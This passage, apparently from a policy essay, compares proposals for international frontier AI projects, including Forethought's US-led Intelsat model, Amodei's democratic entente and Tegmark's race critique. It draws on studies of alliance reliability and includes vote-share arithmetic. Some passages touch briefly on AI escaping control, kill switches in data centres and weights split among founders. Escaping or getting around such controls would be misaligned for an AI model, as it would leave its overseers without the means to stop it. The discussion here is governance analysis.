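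The third premise is that global membership would improve representation less than it seems. Forethought measures the improvement in powers of ten. Replacing a single ruler with a government that represents 100 million people raises the number represented from one to 100 million, which is eight powers of ten. Expanding a coalition with hundreds of millions of people to include all 8 billion adds only about one more. Forethought also points out that most of those with a stake in the outcome are not yet born and would have no vote under either arrangement.

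This is the weakest part of the case. By the same count, replacing one dictator with a junta of ten generals achieves as much as giving the vote to the 90% of humanity that a coalition leaves out, which hardly anyone would accept. Forethought is interested in moral diversity, and the first few hundred million people plausibly bring in most of the views worth hearing. But a vote also protects the voter's interests. People outside a coalition of rich democracies are much poorer on average, so its members can't be expected to share their interests. Their loss is no smaller because future people also lack a vote.

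Forethought's last premise, which it considers its most controversial, is that global democracy might make authoritarian rule more likely. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which, it says, 64% of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project.

These numbers seem to come from Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which covers about 31,000 adults interviewed in 24 countries in early 2023. Pew reports 31%, but as the median across all 24 countries, and it doesn't report 64%. The higher figure may be an average weighted by population. India has about two-fifths of the people in those countries, and 85% of Indians approved of at least one of the two systems, so it would raise such an average a lot. The 31% for likely members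 could be a coincidence or a mistake. Either way, 64% describes the typical respondent's country poorly if half of the countries are at 31% or below.

Even with the right numbers, the survey gives little support to a coalition defined by democracy. Approval of at least one of these systems was highest in India, at 85%, and was 77% in Indonesia, though both countries elect their governments. Pew did not survey China or the Gulf states. Some groups in richer countries also showed substantial approval, including 47% of people with below-median incomes in Britain and 49% of people on the political right in South Korea. In Sweden the national figure was 8%. Pew also counted anyone who thought either system would be a good way to govern, which is a much weaker view than wanting to abolish elections. When it asked what would improve democracy in their country, almost nobody suggested replacing it.

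Feasibility is the only one of these premises that gives the argument much support. It is a good enough reason to expect that no UN-led project will build a frontier model in the next few years, but it has no bearing on whether a narrower project would be fair.

### Most of humanity would have no vote

The EU, Canada and Australia have about 520 million people, or one in sixteen of the world's population. Adding Britain, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand raises this to roughly one in eleven. Forethought calls its own list of founding countries, which includes the United States, "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It defends the list only on the grounds that it may be the one feasible way to get some international control over AGI.

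In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) argues that a closed group can't provide verification or legitimacy. Inspectors need to see what happens in countries that the members don't trust, and those countries are unlikely to admit them under rules they didn't help write. Developing countries are also among the most exposed to an AI-assisted pandemic or cyberattack, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their networks are poorly defended. He proposes that the UN General Assembly begin a process on verifying frontier AI, with the most exposed states given a central role in setting standards.

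Ryan takes the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and its inspection system as proof that rivals can accept common institutions. The best counterexample, which he raises himself, is from 2001, when the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections under the convention that bans biological weapons, and a decade of negotiation failed. He answers that governments should start designing better inspections early. That is sensible, but inspecting AI may be more like inspecting biology than nuclear weapons, because software is easier to hide than a uranium plant.

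He objects to a coalition that writes rules for everyone, but a joint frontier project doesn't have to do that. France didn't ask Kenya for permission to build nuclear submarines, and few people think it had to. If the project were only a European supplier of AI, outsiders could decide whether to buy from it, and they would have one more supplier to choose from than they have today.

Leicht can't rely on this defence, though, because he argues that in the worst case anyone without a frontier model is "at the mercy" of those who own one. If he is right, a successful project would free its members from that position and leave Kenya and Indonesia in it. They might prefer three owners to two, since owners who compete for allies have to offer them something. But they would have good reason to ask for a say in how the owners use the model, not only the right to be customers, and their claim to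 that say grows stronger as Leicht's case for building the model does.

A small group of countries could build the model while a much wider group sets rules for testing it. Leaders including those of Singapore and the United Arab Emirates took a step towards such rules when they endorsed the September call for control of frontier AI models. This arrangement would not satisfy everyone Ryan has in mind, because owners usually have more influence over the rules than anyone else. But it would give outsiders a say over the dangers that affect them without requiring 200 governments to run a laboratory together.

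### China and the "entente"

The largest country that all these coalitions leave out is China, which already has laboratories near the frontier. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed leaving it out, at least at first. He described an "entente" in which democracies would secure their supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and deny their adversaries the means to do the same. They would use their lead to gain military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported them. Eventually even their adversaries would find it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain.

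Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks this would end in disaster. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues that if the West races, China is almost certain to race as well, and both will neglect safety to get ahead. He calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race because he expects developers to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, and an uncontrolled AI would be as bad for the winner as for the loser.

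He would rather governments encourage what he calls tool AI, systems that people can control and use for specific purposes, such as designing medicines. AGI would have to wait until its developers could offer a numerical guarantee of safety, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such safety standards out of self-interest, because neither government wants to lose power to a machine. They could then press other countries to follow.

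The two men disagree mainly about how likely it is that developers will lose control. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei takes seriously the risk that powerful AI might turn on people. He denies that this is inevitable, or that general arguments about AI can even show it to be probable, and he thinks the odds are good if people act carefully. He also greatly fears what a dictator could do with an AI that obeys. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he writes in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), where he also names China as the country most likely to overtake the United States. Who owns a powerful AI matters much more to someone who expects it to obey its owner than to someone who expects it to obey nobody.

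Tegmark's claim that a Western race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one needs more support than he gives it. China was already building advanced models without a coalition of democracies to provoke it, and would probably continue if none formed. Keeping chips from China should slow it down for a time, but it also gives Beijing a stronger reason to make its own, which could speed China up later. According to Leicht, that incentive is why officials in Washington have hesitated to cut China off completely. Tegmark's own plan would also require each government to believe that the other had stopped, and he says little about how they would check.

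Amodei returned to the idea in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with more emphasis on safety. He wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models and governments to be able to block dangerous ones. He still wants democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. But he now describes a coalition that starts with "ideologically aligned democracies" and gradually admits less obvious partners that meet its standards, until ideally the whole world belongs. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the members would share rules and a supply of chips rather than form a single organisation to train a model.

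Admitting new members only after the rules are fixed would address the economists' worry about a shifting majority, as long as those members couldn't later vote to change the rules. It would do less to address the race, because a government outside the coalition would still see its rivals arming themselves with AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that treating AI as a contest with one winner could make conflict between the United States and China more likely, including over Taiwan. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since his company competes with Chinese developers who would have fewer chips. He may still be right, but governments should want evidence from people with less to gain.

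The best defence of the entente is that a developer that is years ahead can stop for some months when a model behaves strangely without losing its lead. Forethought wants its project to have a temporary monopoly for this reason. The defence doesn't apply to a middle-power project, which would at best match the American companies for a few months and would then be under the same pressure to hurry as they are. Leicht's coalition therefore looks worse than Amodei's on racing, because it would add another competitor without giving anybody a large enough lead to slow down.

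Including China in the project would do little to solve this. The United States would have a strong pretext to stop selling the project chips, and China could pass what its engineers learned to its own companies. China also has little reason to help fund a European model a few months behind the ones it is trying to overtake. Including China in agreements on testing and on reporting dangerous incidents is much more realistic. If the project wanted to avoid speeding up the race, it could also offer to accept the same inspections it asked of China.

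## Are liberal democracies more reliable partners?

Leicht's proposal needs members that agree with each other and stay, while Forethought cares most about keeping a powerful AI out of a dictator's hands. Both favour democracies, but this rests on three separate claims: that democracies want similar things from AI, that they keep their promises to one another, and that a group of them is less likely than a single one to turn authoritarian. Each could be true without the others. Two democracies might keep every agreement and still want different models, and a monarchy might pay its share more punctually than any other member.

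### Do democracies want similar things?

The evidence that democracies share aims is indirect. The Atlantic Council's *Why democracies stick together* (2025) proposes a "democratic alliance hypothesis" that democracies are more likely to form alliances and coalitions with each other and rarely join those led by non-democracies. But a common enemy can explain an alliance as well as common values can. NATO, the largest alliance of democracies, began as a defence against the Soviet Union.

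Gartzke and Weisiger (2012) argue that democracies ally eagerly when they are scarce, but that other shared interests matter more as democracies become common. This makes sense, because in a world of autocracies, a government's being democratic is a strong clue to whose side it is likely to be on. Liberal democracies are getting scarcer. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 31, down from 45 in 2009. If Gartzke and Weisiger are right, the remaining ones should be drawing closer together, which is probably the best support available for Leicht's "value floor".

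None of this research concerns AI. The United Arab Emirates joined the September call for control of frontier models, but Britain and France did not. Forethought makes a more modest claim, that democratic governments are more inclined than authoritarian ones to reflect on moral questions, compromise and trade. That would help them settle disagreements, but they might still have many to settle. France has nuclear weapons and Ireland is militarily neutral, so they might disagree about whether armed forces could use the model. They might well compromise, but perhaps not quickly.

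### Do they keep their promises?

Political scientists have mostly studied this question through military alliances, because war shows whether allies keep their commitments. In one of the main studies, published in 2003, Brett Ashley Leeds examined wars between 1816 and 1944 that triggered alliance obligations and checked whether each ally did what its treaty required. In earlier work, she and two colleagues had found that allies kept such promises about three-quarters of the time.

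In the 2003 study, non-democracies broke treaties more often than democracies did, and major powers more often than smaller states. States whose power or political institutions had changed since signing were also more likely to break them. Leeds argues that leaders seldom sign a treaty they expect to violate, so violations happen mainly when circumstances change or when breaking the treaty has few consequences for the state.

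In 2009 Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied alliances that governments abandoned early between 1919 and 1989. They examined the effect of a new leader depending on different supporters from the last one, as when a party of the left replaces one of the right. Such a change made non-democracies more likely to abandon an alliance but made little difference in democracies. This should be the most encouraging result in the literature for Leicht, because it directly addresses his worry about "fickle electorates".

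Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, find instead that democracies were less likely than other states to intervene on behalf of their allies. They measure reliability by these interventions, rather than by how many alliances states had or how long these lasted. They suggest two reasons. Following foreign policy takes voters time, so organised groups have disproportionate influence over it. Elections also regularly bring in governments that want to spend money on different people.

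They think this makes informal promises by democracies especially doubtful, so democracies have the most to gain from formal ones. If so, the long life of democratic alliances may reflect how much democracies need treaties rather than how trustworthy they are.

The studies reach different results partly because they measure different things. Leeds judges allies by the text of their treaties, so an ally that stays out of a war its treaty doesn't cover counts as having met its commitment. A count of interventions that ignores the treaty's terms can make the same ally look unreliable. Studying abandoned treaties can make an unreliable ally look reliable, since a government can leave a treaty in force for decades and still fail to help when the treaty requires it. Few democracies existed before 1945, so the results for that period depend heavily on a handful of countries.

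The results are compatible if democracies are good at keeping specific written obligations and bad at keeping vague ones. Donald Trump has twice taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement, which the Senate never voted to ratify. Governments that expect to lose office may sign binding treaties partly to constrain their successors, and Mattes (2012) studied how this motive affects the kind of alliance leaders choose. A coalition that applied this research would write each member's payments into a ratified treaty rather than a summit statement.

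### From wars to budgets

A promise to defend an ally is conditional, and many governments never have to act on it, whereas members of a frontier project would have to pay every year. Breaking an alliance in wartime is also very public, while paying only four-fifths of what a country owes might hardly make the news. On the other hand, a government prepared to lose lives in a war for its partners could presumably contribute half a percent of GDP to the project.

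NATO's spending target is a closer comparison. In 2014 NATO members said they would aim to spend 2% of GDP on defence within a decade. Three of them met the target at the time, and most of the others reached it only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The pledge was not legally binding, so it is an example of a vague commitment. Democracies did eventually pay, but only slowly and under threat from Russia, and a frontier lab would fail if it had to wait eight years for its money.

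Allies also hedge against each other. After Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden promised to defend "every inch" of NATO territory. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, asks why the pledge failed to reassure Poland, which still raised its military budget by 60% and asked to host American nuclear weapons. Poland's response is only weak evidence that the United States is unreliable, because a country at risk of invasion has good reason to arm itself even if it is 95% sure that its ally will defend it. But members of a joint frontier project would reason in the same way. They would keep up their own national programmes and their access to American models in case the others stopped paying, which would take money and attention away from the project.

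### Which countries would qualify?

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, produces the best-known measure of liberal democracy. It asks country experts, typically at least five per question, to score hundreds of features of a political system, such as censorship and the independence of the courts. It then combines their scores into indices that run from 0 to 1.

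Nord and colleagues use these data to sort countries into four types. A closed autocracy doesn't hold multiparty elections for its executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but they aren't free and fair, or the country lacks sufficient freedom of speech and association. An electoral democracy meets these standards. A liberal democracy also has checks on the executive, protects civil liberties and ensures equality before the law.

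| Type in 2025 | Countries relevant to the proposals |
|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Australia, Finland, Germany, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden |
| Liberal democracy, but possibly electoral | France, Italy |
| Electoral democracy, but possibly liberal | Canada, United Kingdom, United States |
| Electoral democracy | Poland |
| Electoral autocracy | Hungary, India |

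A rule admitting only liberal democracies would exclude Britain and Canada, and Leicht counts Canada among the three most likely founders. Excluding both would cut the combined GDP of his wider group by about 18%. The rule would also remove Britain, Canada and the United States from the nine founding members that Forethought proposes. The EU is a difficult case because only 17 of its 27 members are liberal democracies. Nine are electoral democracies, and admitting the EU as a single member would also admit Hungary.

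The classification of the United States is new. Its score on the liberal democracy index fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, by far its largest one-year drop since the data begin in 1789. V-Dem finds only 36 larger one-year drops among more than 25,000 annual scores for all countries. The likely range for 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, so the decline is much larger than the uncertainty. Most of the decline reflects weaker checks on the president, weaker protection of individual liberties and less media freedom. The experts assess elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still uses the 2024 election, and the November 2026 midterms will not affect the score until the next edition.

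The border between electoral and liberal democracy is much less certain than the American decline. In a commentary printed with the report by Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cut-off points arbitrary, and the project's steering committee doesn't officially endorse the four regime types. Canada and France fall on opposite sides of the line, but either country could belong on the other side.

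Other organisations measure democracy differently from V-Dem. Freedom House, an American organisation, rates political rights and civil liberties, while the Economist Intelligence Unit also considers political participation and political culture (Pew Research Center, 2026). In its index for 2024, the Economist Intelligence Unit called Canada and Britain full democracies but France and South Korea flawed ones, nearly the reverse of V-Dem's result. It also called both India and the United States flawed democracies. Founders could therefore choose their partners first and then find an index whose ratings justify including them.

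Whether a country's democracy is improving or declining may matter more than how the country is currently classified. Nord and colleagues list Britain and Italy among the countries where democracy is in substantial decline, though both remain democracies. In South Korea, the president declared martial law in December 2024, but parliament voted it down within hours and the Constitutional Court later removed him from office. A year ago the country was on V-Dem's list of declining democracies, and now it is close to joining the list of improving ones. A coalition that expelled South Korea in the week of the decree would have needlessly lost a useful member.

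### Would a group be harder to turn authoritarian?

Forethought expects each member to fear that the others might use the project to disempower it, so all will demand checks and balances. It also argues that few leaders of democracies want to become autocrats, so the median leader in the group is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random.

An example shows how much the second reason could matter. Suppose nine leaders have one vote each, and each has an independent 10% chance of wanting to use the project to seize power. The chance that at least five of them want to is about 0.09%, compared with 10% if one leader were in charge. If each leader's chance is 25%, the group's risk rises to about 5%, still well below the 25% risk with one leader.

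Forethought's design gives up much of this protection, because the United States would hold 52% of the votes and most decisions would need only a simple majority. The American president could make those decisions alone, whatever the median leader wanted. The leaders' ambitions are also unlikely to be independent of one another. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries where democracy is declining at the same time, including seven EU members, and politicians learn from what succeeds in neighboring countries.

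Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and what limits to place on its behaviour, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. An authoritarian American government therefore couldn't make the model loyal to itself by a vote. But Forethought also counts enforcing the project's agreements as a major decision, and all the other members together would have at most 48% of the votes, so they couldn't formally punish the United States for anything without its agreement.

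The members' fear of each other is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on any leader's good intentions. But that fear has little to do with democracy, since Saudi Arabia would also fear being disempowered. It is a reason to include several members that don't fully trust one another, which is nearly the opposite of the cohesion Leicht wants.

Forethought also proposes checks that don't require a formal vote on punishment. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and split them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. These checks would make it much harder for one member to take a finished model for itself. They would be weaker once the model was in use, because the weights would then have to be readable inside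 a data centre on some country's territory, and a government that sent soldiers there could try to disconnect the kill switch.

Suppose a member joins as a healthy democracy and elects a would-be autocrat two years later. The new leader inherits a board seat, the country's share of the model weights, and engineers who know how the model works. Forethought says the other governments can oppose a member that becomes more authoritarian. They can probably stop it from taking over the project, but if it already has a working model, they face the same problem as they would with a Gulf monarchy.

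Forethought's draft treaty has no rule for a member that stops being a democracy. It lets members exclude an applicant, and it has a test of "good standing" for countries outside the project. That test covers unauthorised training and attacks on members, not whether a country holds free elections.

### What the EU did about Hungary

The EU does have such a rule, in Article 7 of its founding treaty. Governments can first declare a clear risk that a member will seriously breach the EU's values, if four-fifths of them agree and the European Parliament consents. They can't expel the member, but they can suspend some of its rights, including its vote, once the leaders of all the other members agree that a serious and persistent breach exists.

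The European Parliament began this procedure against Hungary in September 2018. The other governments held several hearings, but they still had not voted on whether there was a clear risk when Hungarians voted Viktor Orbán out of office in April 2026. V-Dem's classification of Hungary describes the country before that election. Because the rule required unanimity, Orbán needed only one other government to block sanctions. For much of this time he could rely on Poland, which was facing the same procedure, and each government promised to block sanctions against the other. After Poland's government changed in 2023, Slovakia's prime minister said he would protect Hungary.

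Withholding money had more effect. In December 2022 the other governments froze about €6.3 billion of EU funds for Hungary over corruption and public contracts, a decision that didn't require unanimity. But Hungary could still bargain with its own vetoes. In December 2023, the day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block aid to Ukraine, the European Commission released about €10 billion of other frozen funds. The Commission said Hungary had earned the money by reforming its courts, but many members of the European Parliament didn't believe it. Orbán vetoed the aid anyway, delaying it until February.

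A joint frontier project would have less leverage over its members than the EU had over Hungary. The EU could withhold money because Hungary receives more from the EU budget than it pays in, but the project would collect money from its members. If an authoritarian government took power in Germany, suspending Germany could cost the project its contribution of about $100 billion.

The founders could still write a better rule than Article 7. The accused member should have no vote, and a supermajority of the others should be enough, so that two backsliding governments can't protect each other. The rule should name specific events, such as cancelling an election or defying the country's highest court. An index such as V-Dem's would be too slow, since its scores for the end of 2025 were published in March 2026. The founders would also argue about which score should trigger the rule.

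The penalty should probably be suspension rather than expulsion. According to Nord and colleagues, countries have reversed about 70% of the democratic declines in the current global wave, often around the first election after the decline began. In Poland, for example, the government changed and the EU closed its case against the country some months later, in May 2024. A suspended member could lose its votes and its access to new models, and regain both once its courts and elections were working again. However, suspension can't recover model weights already in the member's own data centre, so the founders would have to decide before training began whether any government should hold a complete copy.

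## Should the United States be a member?

The United States doesn't need partners' money to build a frontier model, so the case for a coalition it leads must rest on other reasons for now. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest more in 2026 than Leicht's project would spend in four years. The United States could need partners' money later, because Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

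Forethought mainly compares its project with one that the US government would run alone. Allied governments with votes could make it harder for an American president to use a very powerful AI to set up a dictatorship. The rest of the world might accept the project's decisions more readily, and a treaty would probably promise other countries a share of the profits. Together, the members might also get further ahead of their competitors than the United States would alone, which would let them pause at a dangerous point. But Forethought also expects more bureaucracy, which could make the project fall behind or lose control of its AI. Each additional government would also make secrets harder to keep.

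The larger lead is the benefit that depends least on the allies. The United States could get much of it by merging the American laboratories, which doesn't require other countries' votes. The allies would mostly add their part of the chip supply chain, and Forethought suggests guaranteeing that the most advanced chips go only to the project. But TSMC, which manufactures those chips, is in Taiwan, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more willing to join, so the founders couldn't keep that guarantee without Taiwan's cooperation.

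Checking American power is a better reason to include the United States, but how much that matters depends on what would happen without the coalition. Several American companies now compete to build AGI, and Forethought accepts that replacing them with a single project would concentrate power and might reduce innovation. The allies would be helping to create a project worth seizing, then relying on a treaty to stop their strongest member from seizing it. They should want votes in a merged project if the US government was going to merge the companies anyway, but otherwise they might be safer with several competing labs.

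### Allies without votes

Some US-led designs give the allies no formal votes. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) ranks his proposed partnership of companies and allied governments against a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. The partnership comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse. The national project does better on security, and both alternatives do better on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, and he doesn't claim that they settle the debate.

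The partnership would start with a pilot. Members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one cluster in the United States and train one model. If that went well, they would pay for a larger cluster, and decide again every year or two. CERN's members similarly paid for their particle accelerators one at a time. A parliament would find spending in stages much easier to approve than $500 billion at once. Eventually chipmakers would sell their best chips first to the partnership, and perhaps only to it, so private labs would have to join or work on smaller models.

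Belfield thinks formal voting would risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects the US government to consult its allies and then decide. Allies who disagreed could complain or leave. Threatening to leave would give them some leverage while the project still needed Dutch machines and Japanese money, but much less once the chips were running in American data centres under American guard.

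Consulting the allies without giving them votes also weakens his argument that a rival such as China would be less afraid of a surprise attack from a joint project. He thinks a president would struggle to bring the allies into a secret plan, but a president who only has to consult them could choose not to tell them.

His suggestion for finished models is more useful. The partnership could send a model's weights to a licensed company or agency in each member country, and monitor the copies much as inspectors monitor nuclear fuel. In an interruption like the one in June, a copy would help a member more than a vote, because a German licensee with its own copy and data centre could probably have kept working.

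The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes leaving the work to companies and letting people, funds and governments worldwide buy shares in them, many with voting rights. The host government, presumably the American one, would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them. Rich and influential shareholders in many countries would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. No parliament would have to find hundreds of billions, and the necessary stock markets and property laws already exist.

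Bostrom also argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than a US government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everybody owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. He estimates that worldwide share ownership would score perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is more equal but would still leave most people owning next to nothing.

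Shares give their owners influence over a company but not over the government that regulates it. A British fund that owned part of Anthropic in June would have kept its stake while British customers lost access to Fable. Bostrom accepts that Washington might restrict sales abroad but argues that foreign shareholders would at least share in the profits, though these would be of little use to a hospital that needed the model. Still, allied governments could buy shares now without giving up any other plan, and could sell them if they changed their minds.

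### "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes that the United States run the project from day to day and that its allies have formal votes. It argues that the allies need meaningful influence over only a small number of decisions. Forethought models this on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought doesn't currently plan to develop the proposal further.

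The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share secret intelligence, and four countries essential to making chips (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea). They would own the project together with later investors.

| Owner | Share of equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
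| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Only if the buyer is a country |

The founders would invest in proportion to their shares. Countries in good standing would apparently get their 10% free, with half split equally among them and half divided by population. If buyers took all of the last 23%, the United States would therefore pay $52 of every $90 invested, or 58%. On a $1 trillion project, the other investors would save the United States about $420 billion.

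In return, members would stop training large models elsewhere. Training a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations would require the organisation to approve it and check that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research. Countries outside the project that didn't respect the same limit would lose their good standing and all AI-related trade with the members. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

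The ban would affect the allies more than the United States. An American company would probably win the contract, while a Korean lab that wanted to work at the frontier would need permission. Awarding the contract is one of the major decisions that need a larger majority, but approving an outside training run or changing the limit would seem to need only a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. It could approve an American company's request and refuse a Korean one.

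### Counting the votes

Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. Companies' shares don't count, so the American share of the votes depends on who buys the last 23% and on whether countries in good standing can vote with their 10%.

| Who buys the 23% | Can countries in good standing vote? | Total votes | American share | Extra votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
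| Only countries | No | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Only companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only companies | No | 67 | 77.6% | None |

If only companies buy, the United States can therefore pass the two-thirds test alone. It could probably do so at the start in any case, because the project would sell the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs, and unsold shares presumably don't vote either. Some of the most important decisions, such as who builds the AGI and what limits to put on it, would come in those early stages.

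The draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits that only members receive, which suggests that outsiders in good standing couldn't vote. If so, countries would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points before the United States needed anybody else's votes. Even if countries bought all 23, for a total of 100 votes, a friendly government that had bought 15 could give the United States two thirds without the support of any other founder.

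The main protection is a second condition, that two thirds of the founders must also agree. Six of the nine founders would have to consent, so the United States would need the support of five of its eight partners, and any four of them could block it. This check is strong and doesn't depend on who buys shares. But the voting clause in Forethought's draft treaty omits the condition and requires only two thirds of the votes for a major decision.

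This looks like an oversight, because the draft is supposed to spell out the same proposal, but it would be a serious one in a real treaty. Without a requirement for the founders' consent, an American government with 67.5% of the votes could vote to make the model loyal to itself. It could also amend the treaty, since amendments are major decisions, and keep its votes above two thirds by refusing to let another country buy shares.

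Even if the clause were corrected, the United States would still run everything else, including the research and probably the security. A model's developers could ignore the agreed limits without asking for a vote, so the allies would need their own engineers on site. Deployment is a major decision, but using a model inside the project to build its successor may not count as deployment. If AGI can improve itself quickly, as Forethought expects it might, the decision to use it that way could matter more than any other, so the allies should want it listed as a major decision.

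### How Intelsat worked

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces Intelsat to the space race. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win. One suggestion he accepted was a worldwide satellite network. The United States had the technology and money to build it alone, and no ally had pressed it hard to share. It shared the network to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and because foreign countries would have to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

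European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they didn't have the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc instead. The United States insisted on including Australia, Canada and Japan in the talks as a counterweight, which suggests it might do the same if it faced a European bloc in talks about AI.

Under the interim agreement of 1964, each member's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the network. Forethought reports that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. These figures are inconsistent, because later members could take up to 17% of the votes, with the original members all giving up votes in proportion. If later members had taken the full 17%, a share of 60.1% would have fallen to 49.9%, just short of a majority.

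The original text, the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the American share as 61.0%, so Forethought seems to have swapped two digits. With 61.0%, the shares of all 19 prospective members add up to exactly 100%, and a 17% cut leaves the United States with 50.6%.

Fourteen kinds of important decision required more than a majority. To pass them, the United States needed 12.5 points of other members' votes in addition to its own. Australia, Canada and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over certain budgets, contracts, launches or the type of satellite for worldwide coverage, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. A united Europe could therefore delay those decisions but couldn't block them if those three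 countries sided with the United States. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

Forethought should copy this rule more closely. The rule fixes the number of allied votes that the United States needs, so selling shares to companies can't reduce that number to zero. In an AGI project, the United States might need votes from half of the 15% stake that the other founders own.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share of the votes at 40%, and the American company that had managed the network lost that role after a transition. Regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables took away business in the following decades. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. By then, the end of the Cold War had removed much of Washington's original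 reason for sharing.

### Would the same deal work for AI?

The United States once accepted limits on its power that it could have avoided, and later gave up its majority, which is evidence in Forethought's favour. But the American negotiators of 1964 expected their technical lead to shrink, so they gave up little by promising to renegotiate. In AI, the lead may grow. Forethought's interim terms would last until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI makes its owner as powerful as Forethought fears, the United States will have little reason to accept a smaller share five years later.

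The allies' bargaining position would also weaken over time, which didn't happen with satellites. A network over Europe needed European ground stations for as long as it operated. An AGI project needs new chips from abroad only until it has enough, and Forethought acknowledges that American dependence on the supply chain could end at that point. The allies should therefore settle the permanent rules before the data centres are full, rather than leave them for later as Intelsat's members did.

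Intelsat also avoided the hardest problem, because armed forces built separate satellites for their secret communications. An AGI that could manage a telephone company could probably help plan a war too, so sharing the commercial system while keeping the military one at home would be much harder. Intelsat was also cheap, with a planned budget of $200 million (about $2 billion in today's money), and no member had to contribute to costs beyond that estimate.

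Forethought calls the negotiations quick because the treaty was signed two years after the American law that began the process. Two years is a long time in AI, but a delay that long would hurt a US-led project less than Leicht's, because the American companies that might win the contract would keep building models in the meantime.

### Takeover or coercion

If the United States joins the project, the main danger is that it takes over as the strongest member; if it stays out, the main danger is that it coerces the members. Coercion seems much more likely than a takeover, since the US government can refuse licences for chips and has already shown that it will restrict access to a model. But coercion would probably start early, before anyone had built very powerful AI. A government that gave in would lose money and time but could try again.

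A US takeover might be unlikely, but it would come after the project had succeeded, when the allies had the least left to bargain with, and they might never recover. Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, after Britain had helped to develop the atomic bomb. Kill switches and divided model weights could make a takeover harder, if they worked.

Keeping the United States out of the project, however, wouldn't remove the danger of American domination. The leading American companies would still exist, and a president who wanted to dominate other countries could use their models instead. A coalition without the United States protects its members from American domination only if it reaches the frontier and stays there. Votes in a US-led project would give them at least some influence without their having to reach the frontier on their own.

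Intelsat's history also shows how long it can take to escape this kind of dependence. In 1965 Washington barred non-Intelsat communications satellites from being launched from the United States. Forethought dates Ariane, Europe's first launch rocket of its own, to 1979, and the first regional satellite network began operating in 1982. A coalition that depended on American chips would be in a similar position, and 14 years would probably be too long to wait for its own chips.

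Belfield considers a project without the United States very much second best for the allies, partly because Japan and South Korea depend on American protection from China. He thinks threatening to start one might still be useful. If the allies kept their chips and researchers for their own project instead of contributing them to an American one, they would at least slow the United States down compared with China, so the American government would have a reason to include them.

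Forethought recommends something similar. A group of other democracies would form a coalition first and then negotiate a deal with Washington. Forethought lists several threats they could make, including refusing to sell chipmaking machines, selling them to China and banning their citizens from working on American AI projects. It also mentions attacks on data centres. It accepts that governments are nowhere near making such threats today, but thinks they might if they believed that AGI was close. That may be right, but Washington would also be more determined by then. The Dutch experience with ASML suggests that a government can control a chokepoint in the supply chain and still fail to get its way.

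### What each plan assumes about Washington

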